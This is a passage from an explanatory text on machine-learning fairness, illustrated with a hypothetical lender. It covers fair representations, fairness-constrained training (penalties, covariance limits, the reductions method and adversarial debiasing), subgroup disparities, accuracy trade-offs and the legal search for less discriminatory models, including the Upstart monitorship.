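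$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d(x,v_k)}}{\sum_j e^{-d(x,v_j)}}$$

With two prototypes at distances 1 and 2, the probabilities are 73% and 27%. If the prototypes' incomes are $30,000 and $50,000, the method reconstructs her income as 0.73 × 30,000 + 0.27 × 50,000, or about $35,400.

Training adjusts the prototypes to balance three aims. The average probability of each prototype should be the same in both groups, the reconstructed records should resemble the originals, and the probabilities should predict the label well. Park writes in *Fairness in Learning 2* that the purpose is to separate responsibilities. A trusted party produces the new representation, which a vendor can then use however it likes.

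How safe that is depends on what the vendor receives. If the two groups have exactly the same average probability for each prototype, and the vendor gets only one prototype per person, drawn at random according to that person's probabilities, the draw carries no information about the person's group. If the vendor gets the probabilities themselves, equal averages are not enough. Suppose everyone in group A has a 50% probability of the first prototype, while half of group B has 90% and the other half has 10%. Both groups average 50%, but the vendor can tell them apart perfectly. A rule that approved everyone above 80% would approve half of group B and nobody in group A.

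Later methods have tried to close such gaps. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, train the representation against an opposing model that tries to identify a person's group, aiming to let later users make fair predictions on new tasks. This protects against models like the one used in training, but a stronger model might still recover the group. Calegari and colleagues add that such training is often unstable. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, also limit how far the transformation may distort any one person's record, which would guard against changing applicants' records beyond recognition.

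All these methods rely to some degree on the label being sound. If the hospital had repaired its inputs but kept predicting cost, its model would still have identified expensive patients.

### Side effects of ordinary preparation

Dropping incomplete rows can change the groups' approval rates as well as their shares of the data. Suppose income is missing for 100 of the lender's applicants in group A and 150 in group B, and the officers had approved 25 of those in group A and 30 of those in group B. Dropping these rows leaves approval rates of 57.9% for group A and 40.6% for group B. The impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.70, although no applicant's treatment has changed. The data now understate the disparity because the dropped applicants had low approval rates and were disproportionately from group B.

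Filling in the missing values has its own side effects. If the engineer uses the median income of all applicants, she will overstate the incomes of people who earn much less. Using a separate median for each group may be more accurate, but it brings the protected attribute into the inputs. She could also add a column that marks missing incomes, but it would be a proxy for group membership, since in this example 60% of the marked applicants would be from group B, compared with a third of all applicants.

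The choice of variables can also affect disparities. In 2020 the lender Upstart, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax agreed to an investigation of Upstart's model, which used information about applicants' education. According to Black and colleagues, the investigators built models from different subsets of the variables and found one that had a smaller racial disparity but performed somewhat worse.

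*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2019 comparison in which Friedler and colleagues found fairness methods sensitive to how the data was randomly divided into training and test sets. A lender should therefore repeat its own comparison over several random divisions before crediting a cleaning step with a small improvement.

### Testing a repair against audit-study data

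Builders usually evaluate a repair to training data using labels from the same biased source. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Illusion of Fairness* by using an earlier audit study, in which researchers had sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 US job openings. The résumés were comparable except for the applicant's age, so without discrimination the callback rates should have been about equal. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants (aged 29 to 31) and 14% of the older ones (about 50 or 65).

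Sariola and colleagues randomly deleted older applicants without callbacks until both age groups had the same callback rate, then trained models to imitate the employers. They compared the groups' false positive rates, meaning how often a model predicted a callback for people labelled "no callback". With the original labels, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) seemed to favour older applicants by 3.1 percentage points.

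Those labels are misleading, however. If an employer turned down a good older applicant because of her age, a prediction that she should get a callback is scored as an error. Sariola and colleagues therefore corrected the test labels. They estimated how much being younger would raise each applicant's chance of a callback, and used the estimates to switch labels in both groups until the callback rates were equal. Against the corrected labels, the same random forest's false positive rate was 4.2 points higher for younger applicants, and a neural network's was 9.5 points higher. The "roughly 10%" disparity in the paper's summary is the neural network's gap in false positive rates, not a gap in callback rates.

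The error grew when the data were worse. After the researchers removed successful older applicants until the callback gap had doubled, the random forest appeared to favour older applicants by 3.8 points but favoured younger ones by 13.3 on the corrected labels. In another test, they made Spanish, a skill employers liked, far more common among younger applicants. The neural network then appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points but favoured younger ones by 27 on the corrected labels.

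Training the random forest on corrected labels, as well as testing it on them, reduced its gap from 4.2 points to 1.7. The same correction method produced both sets of labels, which weakens this evidence. For older applicants, the published algorithm switches the labels of those with the smallest estimated effect of age, though the text says it targets the people whom age affected most. This may be only an error in the write-up, but it matters for anyone who wants to copy the method.

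The models were also weak predictors. Given one applicant who got a callback and one who didn't, they ranked the one with the callback higher only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study tested deletion, not reweighing. Reweighing may well have the same problem, because both methods equalise the rates in the training data without identifying which decisions were unfair.

The 10% figure is less certain than the finding that equal rates can hide a disparity, which follows from how biased labels enter the calculation. Overall rates can also mislead in a working system. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 entries in the hiring pipeline of Barcelona's public employment agency and found that nearly identical overall results for men and women hid substantial disparities.

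The lender could run a small audit study by giving its loan officers pairs of invented applications that differ only in a detail suggesting the applicant's group, such as a name, and comparing their decisions. If the officers treat both applications in each pair alike, the gap in their past approvals probably has another cause, and reweighing those approvals would be the wrong fix.

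## Putting fairness constraints into training

Balanced training data can still produce a model with unequal approval rates, as the lender's debt table showed. The lender can instead limit the gap in the model's own decisions while the model is learning. Training normally searches for the settings $\theta$ that minimise the average loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. A fairness constraint adds a condition to that search:

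$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |r_A(\theta)-r_B(\theta)|\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on applicant $i$, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two groups' selection rates, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.03, the lender seeks the model with the lowest loss among those whose approval rates for the two groups differ by at most three percentage points. For equalized odds, true and false positive rates replace the selection rates. The training data must record each person's group, but the finished model need not take it as an input.

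### Penalties and constraints

Many builders drop the condition and add the gap to the loss instead:

$$\min_\theta\ \text{average loss}+c\,|r_A(\theta)-r_B(\theta)|$$

The weight $c$ sets how much extra loss to accept for a smaller gap. If the training problem is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), some value of $c$ leads to the same model as the constraint. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small example in which no weight works. Any weight below 1 gives a solution that ignores the limit, while weights above 1 give one that is far stricter than the limit requires and has a high loss.

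Ramirez and colleagues also compared fixed penalties with a constrained method, which adjusts the penalty weight during training. The task required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights, and none produced exactly 70%. The closest one that met the requirement overshot it and gave 74% accuracy. The constrained method hit the target for 15 of 20 step sizes and reached 84% accuracy. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight, but each attempt requires a full training run.

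Another argument for using constraints instead of penalties is accountability. Raising the permitted gap $\varepsilon$ from 0.03 to 0.06 visibly relaxes a requirement. Lowering the penalty weight $c$ also allows a larger gap, but it looks like routine tuning. This difference matters to a lender that has to document its thresholds. A penalty is still reasonable if a smaller gap is preferred but not required.

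### The covariance limit

Both forms have a practical problem because selection rates are based on counts. If training changes the model slightly, every applicant's score moves a little, but usually nobody crosses the cut-off and the rates stay the same. When one person in group B does cross it, that group's rate jumps by 0.1 points. Most training methods calculate how a tiny change in each setting would affect the result, but here a tiny change almost always has no effect.

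Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, replaced the count with a smooth quantity. For each applicant they take $d_\theta(x_i)$, the distance from the model's decision boundary, which is positive for approvals and negative for refusals. They then limit its covariance with group membership $z_i$ (1 for group A, 0 for group B):

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\bar z)\,d_\theta(x_i)\right|\le c$$

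In this formula, $c$ is a limit on the covariance, not a penalty weight. With two groups, the covariance equals the difference between the groups' average distances, multiplied by both groups' shares of the data. For linear models, the constraint is convex, so training stays easy.

However, equal average distances don't guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose four applicants in group A have distances of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and four in group B have 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both averages are zero, because the one applicant in group B who is far above the boundary offsets the three below it. The covariance is therefore zero, but the model approves half of group A and a quarter of group B.

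Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, call this the surrogate-fairness gap. In two of the three datasets they examined, more than 5% of people lay unusually far from the boundary, and the model gave almost all of them the favourable prediction. As a remedy, they pass each distance through an S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-wd})$, which can't go below 0 or above 1. In the example above, the smooth measure shows a gap of 6 points when $w$ is 1 and about 24 when $w$ is 5, close to the true 25. But a very steep curve makes the measure nearly a count again, and training stalls for the same reason as before.

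In their own tests, Zafar and colleagues considerably narrowed the gaps between groups' rates of favourable predictions, often with little loss of accuracy. On US census data, the model did this by giving the favourable prediction to fewer men and more women. On a bank's marketing data, it only took favourable predictions away from the group that had more of them, because that reduced accuracy less. A lender could likewise reach parity by refusing more applicants from the group with the higher approval rate without approving any more from the other group, so it should check each group's approval rate as well as the difference between them.

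### The reductions method

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, found a way to work with the counts directly by treating training as a game between two players. One player sets a penalty for violating each constraint, and the other trains the model that does best under those penalties. The second player's task is ordinary training with weighted examples, so any learning algorithm that accepts weights works.

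For demographic parity, each group's selection rate may be at most $\varepsilon$ above or below the overall rate. Two groups therefore give four constraints. After each round, the first player updates a running score $s_k$ for each constraint and turns the scores into prices $\lambda_k$:

$$s_k\leftarrow s_k+\eta\,(v_k-\varepsilon),\qquad \lambda_k=C\,\frac{e^{s_k}}{1+\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $v_k$ is how far the group's rate lies from the overall rate in the direction that constraint $k$ limits, $\eta$ is the step size and $C$ caps the sum of the prices. The prices change the cost of approving anyone in group $g$ by

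$$\delta_g=\frac{\lambda_g}{p_g}-\sum_a\lambda_a$$

where $\lambda_g$ is the price for a rate that is too high minus the price for one that is too low, and $p_g$ is the group's share of the data.

Suppose the lender knows which of its 3,000 applicants would repay. Let $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $\eta = 2$ and $C = 1$. All scores start at zero, so the four multipliers are equal and cancel out. The first round is therefore ordinary training. Suppose it produces the familiar model, which approves 56.25% of group A, 37.5% of group B and 50% overall.

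| Constraint | Violation $v_k$ | New score $s_k$ | New price $\lambda_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's rate too high | 0.0625 | 0.085 | 0.221 |
| A's rate too low | −0.0625 | −0.165 | 0.172 |
| B's rate too high | −0.125 | −0.290 | 0.152 |
| B's rate too low | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.251 |

The net price is 0.049 for group A and −0.099 for group B. Approving someone in group A now costs 0.12 more than before, and approving someone in group B costs 0.25 less. Refusing a person who would repay costs 1, as before. These costs translate into a weight for each training example. Suppose the second model approves 52% of group A and 46% of group B. Both violations have shrunk, but group B is still 4 points below the overall rate, so the weights move further in the third round:

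| Training example | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repays | 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Group A, defaults | 1 | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| Group B, repays | 1 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| Group B, defaults | 1 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

In the second round, a model given each applicant's group would approve people in group A who have at least a 56% chance of repaying, and those in group B who have at least a 38% chance. A model without this information can only favour characteristics that are more common in group B, which creates the unfairness within groups that Lipton and colleagues demonstrated with hair length.

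The tolerance limits each group's distance from the overall rate, so the gap between two groups can be larger than the tolerance. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of fact sheets on fairness methods, gives the maximum gap as twice the tolerance for one packaged version. Group B's distance from the lender's overall rate is two-thirds of the gap, so a tolerance of 2 points allows a gap of 3.

The rounds end when neither player could gain more than a small amount $\nu$ by changing strategy. The result is a randomised classifier, which picks a model at random from all the rounds for each decision. Suppose half the models approve 53% of group A and 44% of group B, while the other half approve 48% and 54%. Each model violates the constraint, but on average they approve 50.5% and 49%, which meets it. But two identical applicants can get different answers, and a lender would find it awkward to explain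 a refusal that depended on a random draw.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the randomised classifier's error on new people from the same population is close to the lowest that the constraint allows. Each group's violation can exceed the tolerance by about $(1+2\nu)/C$, plus a term that, for most types of model, shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of people in that group. The proof assumes that each round finds the best model for its weights, which nobody can ensure for a neural network. With $C$ at 1, as in the example, the guarantee is useless because it allows a violation of at least 1, and no rate can be off by more than that. To bring $(1+2\nu)/C$ down to 2 percentage points, the lender would need to raise the cap $C$ to about 50, and the maximum number of rounds grows with the square of the cap.

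The method can't enforce equal precision or calibration because the people each rate covers must be specified in advance, and the set of approved applicants changes with every model.

On four datasets, Agarwal and colleagues found that their method matched or beat Kamiran and Calders's reweighing and relabelling, as well as adjustments made after training. Reweighing often left a substantial disparity. But all the methods compared received the protected attribute as an input, so the results don't show how well the constraint works when the law keeps that attribute out of the model.

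A lender that wants a single, non-random model can try a grid of penalty weights on the fairness constraints and keep the best model. *FIFA* (2022), which builds on the reductions method, notes that this also saves memory with large models, because the randomised classifier has to store every model it might draw. With two groups, the grid has one dimension for demographic parity. With four groups it has three, or six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too much computation.

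### Training against an adversary

Neural networks allow another approach. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell train a second model, the adversary, to predict a person's group from the first model's prediction. If even a good adversary does no better than chance, the first model's predictions carry no information about the group, so they satisfy demographic parity. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome, so the prediction helps it only if it contains information about the group that the outcome doesn't.

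If $g$ is the gradient of the predictor's loss and $h$ is the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's settings, each training step moves those settings against

$$g-\operatorname{proj}_h g-\alpha h$$

The middle term removes the part of $g$ that lies along $h$, so that the update doesn't help the adversary as a side effect. The last term makes the adversary's task harder. Suppose the predictor has two settings, $g$ is (1, 1), $h$ is (1, 0) and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Ordinary training would lower both settings equally. The adversarial step lowers the second by the same amount but raises the first by half as much, because lowering the first would help the adversary.

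Zhang and colleagues tested the method on census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining differences in error rates between men and women were not statistically significant. Their counts show where the equality came from:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
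| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Precision | 73.0% | 51.1% | 74.7% | 77.5% |

The model correctly identified only two more high-earning women than before. It closed the gap by missing more high-earning men and by wrongly labelling 193 more women as high earners. If these labels were loan approvals, half of the women approved would default. The table shows the conflict between equalized odds and equal precision in practice.

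The method is also hard to train. Zhang and colleagues wanted equalized odds, but at first their models often ended up closer to demographic parity. They had to increase $\alpha$ gradually while shrinking the step size, and they warn that poor settings make training diverge quickly. They prove that the method reaches its target, but only under conditions that they acknowledge most neural networks don't meet. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) reported that such methods removed only part of the bias in language models and often trained unstably. It proposed using several adversaries that learn to detect different signals.

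### Whether the constraint holds for new applicants

A model that meets its constraint on the training data may still break it on new people, even if they come from the same population. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, trained small networks to predict high income from US census data. Using data from Virginia, they limited how far the average loss in each of five marital-status groups could lie from the mean. A network trained with a tuned penalty met all the limits on the training data but eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people on the test data. Three constrained methods performed about as well overall and needed less tuning.

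The Oklahoma experiment, with 17,917 people, limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people. Without this constraint, the violation of equalized odds (where 0 means none) was 0.124 in training and 0.155 on test data. The best constrained method reduced these to 0.091 and 0.108 but raised test error from 20.9% to 22.3%. On a measure related to equal precision, a second method did well in training, at 0.057, but scored 0.221 on test data, far worse than with no constraint.

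A third method kept the loss gap smallest, yet its equalized-odds violation in training was 0.139, slightly worse than without a constraint. Average loss is another stand-in for the rates, so this may be the surrogate problem again. (The paper is inconsistent about whether this method favoured the constraint or the loss.)

Part of the difficulty is sample size. With 3,000 applicants, the gap in selection rates has a standard error of 1.9 points (the denominator in the lender's significance test), so a 95% interval could extend 3.8 points either way. The lender could not reliably verify a 3-point limit on one sample of that size. Yao and colleagues derive a variance bound that limits how wide the interval can get when groups are smaller. If group B had only 100 applicants, the margin could be about 10 points. To reduce it to 2 points, the lender would need about 2,400 people in group B, even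 if group A were unlimited. Equalized odds needs even more data because the true positive rates depend only on the people who would repay, 1,200 in one group and 400 in the other, which gives a margin of 5.7 points.

These margins apply to data the model was not trained on. On the training data, the gap will tend to look smaller than it is, because training selected a model that closes it there. The lender should therefore check the constraint on applicants left out of training, and it could train with a tighter tolerance than it needs. Zafar and colleagues ran into the small-group problem in their census data. The race category "Other" made up 0.8% of the records, or about 360 people, and the model never reached parity for that group.

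Noise added for privacy may also weaken a fairness constraint. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) trained models on synthetic records that protect privacy by limiting how much any one person's data can affect the records. The reductions method kept accuracy close to that of an unconstrained model but reduced disparities less than the best methods that act before or after training.

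### Subgroups

A model can satisfy a constraint on race and another on sex while treating one combination of the two badly. Suppose half the lender's applicants in each group are women, and the constrained model makes these decisions:

| | Men approved | Women approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 50% |
| Group B | 350 of 500 (70%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 50% |
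| Both groups | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The impact ratio is exactly 1 both by group and by sex, but it is 0.43 for women in group B compared with men in group B. If group B were Black applicants, separate tests of race and sex would both miss the harm to Black women.

The lender can treat each combination as a separate group, as Agarwal and colleagues did with sex and race in one experiment. That soon becomes impossible as attributes are added, since ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, with about three of the lender's applicants in each. The software that Kliachkin and colleagues released can define up to 5.7 billion subgroups, far more than the US population. In 2018, Michael Kearns and co-workers extended the reductions method to combinations of attributes. In their version, one player searches for the subgroup with the worst violation, weighted by its size, so the lender doesn't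 have to list every subgroup in advance. The weighting keeps tiny subgroups from dominating by chance, but it also lets a small subgroup suffer a large disparity without violating the constraint.

### What a constraint costs in accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether fairness has to reduce accuracy, and much of the disagreement is over whether the labels are correct. Suppose the labels are correct and the lender has a perfect model, which approves only the applicants who would repay, 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Demographic parity would then force the model to make errors. The way to equalise the approval rates with the fewest errors is to approve 60% of group B as well, which means 200 loans to people who will default, or errors in 6.7% of all decisions. Equalized odds would not reduce this model's accuracy, because it makes no errors in either group. An imperfect model usually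 does lose accuracy under equalized odds, as the census results above show.

If the labels are biased past decisions, however, part of the measured loss of accuracy may not be real, as with Kamiran and Calders's tests. Suppose half of each group deserves approval, and the loan officers judged group A perfectly but turned down 100 of the 500 deserving people in group B. If a model approves exactly the deserving people, its decisions differ from 100 of the 3,000 labels, so its measured accuracy is 96.7%. A model that repeats the officers' mistakes scores 100%. A parity constraint could even make the decisions more accurate, if it leads the model to approve the 100 deserving people the officers turned down.

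Zafar and colleagues recommend equal selection rates when the training labels reflect past bias. When the true outcomes are known, they say this measure can mislead and prefer to compare error rates. Kliachkin and colleagues treat a trade-off with accuracy as a general feature of fairness measures. Agarwal and colleagues are more optimistic because most methods in their tests removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, though errors rose noticeably on Dutch census data.

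It helps to measure how fairness constraints affect outcomes that people care about, such as employment. In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) estimated how unemployed people in Switzerland would fare under different rules for assigning them to job programmes. They adjusted the data rather than the training, but the same question applies to training constraints. Making the assignments much less dependent on protected attributes reduced average employment chances only slightly. Some people still gained and others lost, mostly among those who already had weaker ties to the labour market.

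For the invented lender, repayment is a better label than its officers' opinions, so a drop in accuracy would probably be a real cost. If it can't accept much of one, it can reverse the problem. Zafar and colleagues also propose setting a maximum loss and minimising the covariance within it:

$$\min_\theta\ \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\bar z)\,d_\theta(x_i)\right|\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta)\le(1+\gamma)\,L(\theta^*)$$

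where $L(\theta^*)$ is the loss of the unconstrained model. With $\gamma$ at 0.02, the lender accepts at most 2% more loss and gets the smallest covariance available at that price. They designed this version for the US business-necessity test. With $\gamma$ at zero, it can help only if several models tie for the lowest loss. That is rare for a simple linear model but common for more flexible ones.

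## Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender whose model clearly predicts repayment can still lose a disparate-impact case if the claimant proves there is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity. Claimants once had to think of a different test or credit rule, but with machine learning, a developer can produce hundreds of alternatives by changing a few settings and retraining the model.

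### Why equally accurate models treat groups differently

Most prediction tasks have many models with nearly the same accuracy, because models can make the same number of errors on different people. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. The hypothetical lender's model makes 700 errors in 3,000 decisions: it refuses 400 people who would repay and approves 300 who would default. Suppose a second model makes the same decisions in group A, but in group B it approves 50 more people who would repay and 50 more who would default. It also makes 700 errors, so its accuracy is still 76.7%. But group B's approval rate rises from 37.5% to 47.5%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.667 to 0.844.

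The second model may still be less profitable, because a default usually costs a lender more than a good loan earns. Before comparing models, the lender has to decide whether "equally good" means equally accurate or equally profitable.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that multiplicity should make developers and lenders responsible for looking for alternatives. If an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity almost always exists, a lender can hardly call its own model necessary before making a reasonable effort to find one. Claimants are badly placed to do this search because the straightforward methods require the trained model or much of its training data (*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, 2025). Developers already compare many models for accuracy, so comparing disparities as well adds little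 work.

A duty to search for a less discriminatory model has some precedent. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* that an employer claiming business necessity had to show that no acceptable alternative had a smaller racial effect. In 1975, however, the Supreme Court described alternatives as something the claimant could prove, and Congress adopted that framework in 1991. Black and colleagues argue that the Supreme Court never expressly rejected the *Lorillard* rule. But the 1991 statute requires claimants to prove an alternative, so the duty to search is mainly a proposal for what the law should require.

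A search for a less discriminatory model may achieve little. A very accurate model has few errors to redistribute, and nobody knows in advance which change will reduce the disparity most.

### Running the search

The lender first divides its data into three parts, one for training the candidates, one for choosing among them and one for checking the final choice. It then trains many models, varying the input variables, the treatment of missing values, the weight on a fairness penalty, and the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the depth of a decision tree). For each model it records accuracy and impact ratio, and plots one against the other. These candidates are invented:

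| Candidate | Accuracy | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 76.7% | 0.67 |
| New random seed | 76.8% | 0.69 |
| Shallower trees | 76.0% | 0.68 |
| Without "time at current address" | 76.4% | 0.75 |
| Without that variable, light fairness penalty | 76.1% | 0.81 |
| Heavy fairness penalty | 73.5% | 0.93 |

The lender can discard the model with shallower trees, because the one with the light penalty is better on both measures. Its choice among the rest depends on how much accuracy it is willing to lose. If it accepts no loss, it can only change the random seed, which barely moves the ratio. If it accepts a loss of up to one standard error of the current model's accuracy (0.8 points on 3,000 applicants), it can use the light penalty and reach a ratio of 0.81. If it accepts a 5% relative loss, accuracy can fall to 72.8%, and it can also use the heavy penalty.

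The lender should set this tolerance before it sees the results, or someone may pick one that fits a favoured model. It should also record the candidate models, the data and its reasons. *Engineering the Law-Machine Learning Translation Problem* (Hanson, Lewkowicz and Verboven, 2025) explains that a good score on a fairness metric can make compliance plausible but can't prove it. The record therefore needs both the numbers and a legal argument for the metric and the threshold.

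Training more candidate models may produce a less discriminatory one, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes a method by Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun that uses mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation that can handle yes-or-no decisions exactly. The method searches for less discriminatory linear models while limiting the false positive and false negative rates. Mixed-integer solvers also calculate a bound on the best possible result. If the upper bound on the invented lender's impact ratio were 0.72, no linear model using the lender's variables could reach 0.80 on that dataset within those error limits. This wouldn't rule out a higher ratio with decision trees, other variables or next year's applicants.

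### Alternatives that fail on new applicants

A claimant can almost always produce a model that looks better on existing data. Laufer and colleagues give the extreme example of a rule that approves everyone in the old data who repaid, and everyone who applied after the model's release. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity among the later applicants, but it is useless for lending. No court would accept it, yet a flexible neural network can memorise its training data in much the same way.

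Developers test a model on data they held back to check how well it works on new people. By the time of a lawsuit, there may be no unseen data left. Laufer and colleagues therefore count a model as a less discriminatory alternative only if a court finds it reasonable to expect that, on new people, it will be at least as accurate as the existing model and have a significantly smaller disparity. Under that standard, a court might distrust a complex neural network that beats a simple model only on data everyone has already examined.

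If two models look the same before release, a lender may pick one arbitrarily and learn only from later applications that the other has a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues would judge the lender's past conduct on the data it had before release, but they acknowledge that later data would give a better idea of which model to use from then on.

Picking the best of many candidate models can mislead even an honest lender. With 3,000 applicants, the standard error of the gap in selection rates is 1.9 percentage points. If 100 candidates had the same true gap and independent measurement errors, the smallest measured gap would be about 4.8 points below the true one. In practice, candidates are tested on the same applicants, so their errors overlap and the understatement is smaller, but the lender still needs to check the chosen model on the third part of its data.

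Laufer and colleagues measured how much of the improvement survives such a check. They generated 10,000 models per method by retraining on random resamples of the data or changing the random seed. They then simulated a developer who compares 100 models, picks the one with the smallest gap on evaluation data, and tries it on separate test data. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict who earns over $50,000, the chosen model compared with the average candidate as follows:

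| Model and method | Change in gap (points) | Change in utility (points) | Choice also had the smallest gap on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampling | −4.5 | −1.1 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampling | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 | +1.3 | 30% |
| Random forest, resampling | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |

Utility here is the true positive rate minus a multiple of the false positive rate. The random forests improved on both measures, so narrowing the gap does not always reduce accuracy. But the gains were small. Raising group B's approval rate by one percentage point would move the invented lender's impact ratio only from 0.667 to 0.684.

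On the much smaller German Credit dataset, where the initial disparity was very small, no method reduced the gap significantly. The chosen model had the smallest gap on test data in only 0.4% to 1.8% of runs, about the rate expected from picking one of 100 models at random. A good-faith search can therefore reject models that later turn out to be less discriminatory, and Laufer and colleagues advise against punishing firms for rejecting them.

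They also examine two excuses a firm might offer. The first is that accuracy and equal selection rates are incompatible. That is true only above a certain level of performance. If group A has the higher base rate, a rule with no disparity and at least the current model's utility exists whenever that utility is no higher than

$$U^*=1-\min\left(\frac{n_A}{n_+},\ \frac{\lambda\, n_B}{n_-}\right)(p_A-p_B)$$

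Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the group sizes, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers who would repay and default, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the base rates, and $\lambda$ is the weight on false positives. When $\lambda$ is 1, the lender's limit is 1 − 0.714 × 0.2 = 0.86. Its current model has a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 21.4%, so its utility is 0.54, far below the limit. Different base rates alone therefore don't make the current disparity unavoidable. But the lender may not be able to train a model that reaches the limit, because the formula assumes perfect knowledge of who will repay.

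The difficulty of the search is also no excuse for failing to find a substantially better model, though it does excuse a firm from finding the least discriminatory one. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any better rule exists is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. With only 40 types of applicant, a firm has about a trillion ways to choose which types to approve. But a firm that knows the population's true distribution can efficiently get as close to the best rule as it likes.

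### The dispute over Upstart's model

The most detailed public record of a real search comes from the investigation of Upstart's lending model. Two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, had raised concerns that the model's use of education data could disadvantage communities of color. The groups and Upstart appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

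Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) found that the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for starting a search. The monitor then retrained the model with different combinations of variables and hyperparameters. Its rules barred it from recommending a model that created significant new disparities for another group or was noticeably less accurate at predicting a group's risk. It did not check the accuracy condition for the alternative it identified.

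Upstart measures its model by the error in its predictions of default and early repayment. The monitor calculated that the average error had a standard error of 10 points, and proposed to treat any alternative within 10 points of the current model as equivalent. Two candidates illustrate the choice:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Impact ratios | Higher for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
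| Accepted loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Either model would have raised Upstart's direct revenue, because Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, but would have lowered its lenders' and investors' expected profits. The profit estimates were calculated as if the current model's predictions were correct, although the monitor's analysis suggested that the model overpredicted default. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, which predicted default about as well as the current model, but Upstart replaced the current model before the monitor finished its analysis.

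Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but rejected the rule for how much accuracy loss is acceptable. Upstart said its business depends on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy.

The monitor and Upstart were measuring different things. Suppose a model's errors on five portions of the data are 472, 486, 500, 514 and 528. The average is 500, with a standard error of about 10. An alternative that is 5 points worse on every portion averages 505, which is within that standard error, so the monitor would count it as equivalent. Upstart compares the models portion by portion, so it would find the same 5-point loss on all five and conclude that the alternative is reliably worse.

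Upstart has the better statistical argument. The monitor's interval depends partly on how much testing the lender does. With 15 portions instead of five, the interval would have been about 5 points. A lender with less data would generally have a wider interval, so it would have to accept larger losses for reasons unrelated to its business.

Even a reliable difference in accuracy can be too small to matter. Upstart typically doesn't update its model for a gain of less than one point. In one test by the monitor, an alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter, though the monitor had used later data to choose the variables, which weakens this evidence. Some other lenders accept a 5% deterioration in their accuracy measure. The monitor warned that a lender insisting on exact equality would rarely if ever adopt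 an alternative, and that its testing could become "window-dressing". A tolerance based on profit would avoid both problems, but the lender would still have to say how much profit it must give up.

### How much loss the law tolerates

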